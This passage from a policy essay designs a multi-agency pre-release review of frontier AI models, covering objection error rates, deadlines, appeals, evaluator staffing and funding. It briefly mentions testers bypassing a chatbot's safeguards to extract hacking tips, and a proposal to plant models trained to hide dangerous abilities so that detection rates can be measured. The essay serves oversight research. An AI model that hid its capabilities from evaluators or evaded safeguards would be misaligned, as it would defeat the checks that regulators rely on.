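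Suppose the second test confirms 90% of correct objections and 5% of mistaken ones. The agencies would then hold only 1.2% of safe models after the second test, instead of 22.6%. The biological agency would stop 54% of the models that only it can recognise as dangerous, instead of 60%, so it would still miss almost half of them. If its first test caught 80% of these models, the share stopped would rise to 72%, so better tests would help more than further changes to the voting rule.

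### The clock and what happens when it runs out

If the five agencies each take 30 days, the review takes 150 days when they work one after another and 30 when they all start on the first day. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of task that the best public models can complete would grow to about 2.6 times its current length during the longer review, and by 21% during the shorter one. After 150 days, the developer might already have a successor ready, and few customers would still want the model the agencies were approving.

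The one advantage of working in sequence is that later agencies can skip a model that an earlier one has stopped. But most models are probably safe, and with a 5% rate of mistaken objections, skipping would save less than a tenth of the work on safe models.

A parallel review takes as long as its slowest agency. If each of five agencies finishes on time in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five finish on time in only 59%. The default outcome when an agency answers late will therefore matter in many cases.

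The developer of a hosted model may release it after 30 days if no agency has objected. An objection adds 15 days for the second test. An agency that is late can finish its work after release, and the lead agency can still restrict the model if the results are bad.

The rule is stricter for open weights, where the developer needs an answer from both the cyber and biological agencies, while silence from the other three counts as consent. From day 45, the developer can ask an appeal panel to order a late agency to decide. The law would have to keep the cyber and biological agencies' testers working when government funding lapses, or a budget dispute could block a release for months.

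### Secrets, appeals and revision

The agencies need to share evidence without spreading dangerous details. All five can read the main file, but working attack code, pathogen details and classified intelligence go into sealed annexes that only cleared staff at the lead agency and the agency concerned can open. The model's weights stay on the developer's computers or in a secure government centre.

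Within 30 days of a decision, the lead agency publishes a summary of the tests, their conditions and the result. The law has to require this, because publication can otherwise stop without explanation. In June 2026, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the American centre had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Yet NIST, the centre's parent institute, uses the number of published reports to measure the centre's performance.

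A developer can appeal a decision to a standing panel of a judge and two technical experts, who must rule within ten days. The developer sees all the unclassified evidence, and a lawyer with security clearance sees the rest on its behalf. During the appeal, a hosted model can remain available to vetted users, but the weights stay private. After the panel rules, either side can go to an ordinary court. The panel costs money and may be idle for months, but its experts make the ten-day deadline more realistic.

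The lead agency revises the tests every six months. At the current pace, the length of tasks the best models can complete would roughly triple in that time. The agency reviews the compute trigger every year and can raise or lower it. The scheme expires after three years unless legislators renew it. The deadline forces them to look at the results, although a deadlocked legislature could let a useful law lapse.

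Those results should include the error rates, since the 5% and 60% above are only assumptions. To measure the catch rate, researchers could train models to hide a known dangerous ability and slip them into the agencies' normal work. This would take time, because even 20 planted models would give only a rough estimate. An agency with a true catch rate of 60% would usually find between 8 and 16 of them.

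### What the testing bodies can handle

No existing American, British or European testing body was built for this workload. Britain's AISI is the best equipped. It reports funding of £66 million a year, although Metreweli put the figure at £80 million in a December speech. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October, HM Treasury announced another £120 million for AISI (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

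Even so, hiring is difficult. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advert from August 2026, gives a usual pay range of £65,000 to £145,000. At the top of the range, almost half is a technical allowance added to the base salary. Candidates need security clearance and should normally have lived in Britain for five years, which rules out many specialists. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

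The institute's speed suggests that 30 days can be enough for a focused test. The New York Times reports that the institute's team needed about six hours to get around the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and extract hacking tips. The institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. But an investigation as deep as METR's study of research at Anthropic would not fit into 30 days.

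ABC News puts the American centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. For 2027, NIST requested an increase from $11 million to $27 million, with 34 more posts. The request budgets about $144,000 or $169,000 a year each for most of the new technical staff. IFP assumes about $195,000 and expects senior researchers to need more.

NIST planned to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the increase, and four without it. The centre may test other models without publishing the results, but a checkpoint that had to examine 30 models a year would still need far more capacity.

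Funding is also uncertain. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the House's draft budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14% from 2026, so more money for AI testing could mean less for other research. FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment in July to raise the centre's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could say exactly what the centre would need.

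IFP estimates that a useful centre would need at least $26 million a year, and that doing everything in the administration's AI plan would cost $84 million. Computing makes up only about $6 million of the larger budget. That would pay for more than 30,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, so skilled staff are the tighter limit for hosted models. However, IFP expects tests to last many years before they need major updates. Zero Energy did not last nearly that long, so building tests could cost much more than IFP estimates.

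Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most people in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. But a SaferAI researcher told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even with all the posts the Commission has requested, the office's safety and compliance teams would have only 110 people between them.

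### Shared test centres and outside assessors

If one shared centre needs about 12 people to test 30 models a year, five agencies that each ran every test would need 60. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, including overheads, the centre would cost $4.2 million a year and the five agency teams $21 million. Adding three specialists at each agency, who could run the second tests, would bring the centre's total to 27 people and about $9.5 million a year. These figures leave out the cost of building the tests.

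Releases do not arrive evenly, though. If an average of two and a half models a month arrived at random, four or more would arrive in about one month in four. Twelve people could test fewer than three models in 30 days, so the centre would miss its deadline in those months unless it had spare staff or outside help.

For the United States, IFP suggests that the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security could help build tests for biological and chemical weapons, and that other agencies could buy evaluations from the centre or lend it staff. IFP regards the purchases and staff loans as stopgaps. If a centre depended on them permanently, the agency with the most money might get its tests done first, so each of the five agencies should have a guaranteed share of the testers' time.

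Outside assessors could handle the extra work in busy months. The Federation of American Scientists proposal names the research centres at MITRE and MIT, the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. In this design, the lead agency accredits several such bodies and assigns one to each case, so the developer cannot pick the most lenient.

Funding could also create a conflict of interest. IFP supports a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for some of the centre's activities. HM Treasury reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. This may be worthwhile for research on detecting pathogens, but testers who can delay a company's product should not depend on its gifts. A compulsory filing fee, paid into a common fund, would avoid that dependence.

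The agencies can use the same file, updated as the model changes, at the other stages of development and use. The health agency takes the lead once a company builds the model into a medical product, because the main questions are then about patients rather than networks.

| Stage | Lead agency | Supporting agencies | Evidence | Strength of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Cyber | Biological, privacy | Planned compute, data sources and protection of the weights | Notification |
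| Internal use | Cyber | Biological | Regular risk reports and any containment failures | Disclosure to the agencies |
| Hosted release | Cyber | Biological, consumer, privacy, health | The shared file and the five assigned tests | 30-day standstill, plus 15 days after an objection |
| Open-weight release | Cyber | Biological, consumer, privacy, health | The same tests, repeated after retraining the model to stop refusing requests | Approval from the cyber and biological agencies, standstill for the others |
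| Medical product | Health | Privacy, consumer | Tests of the finished product, including a trial with its answers hidden from staff | Approval for higher-risk uses |
| Operation | Cyber, which passes each case to the agency concerned | All the others | Incident reports, complaints and substantial changes | Notification, with power to restrict the model in an emergency |
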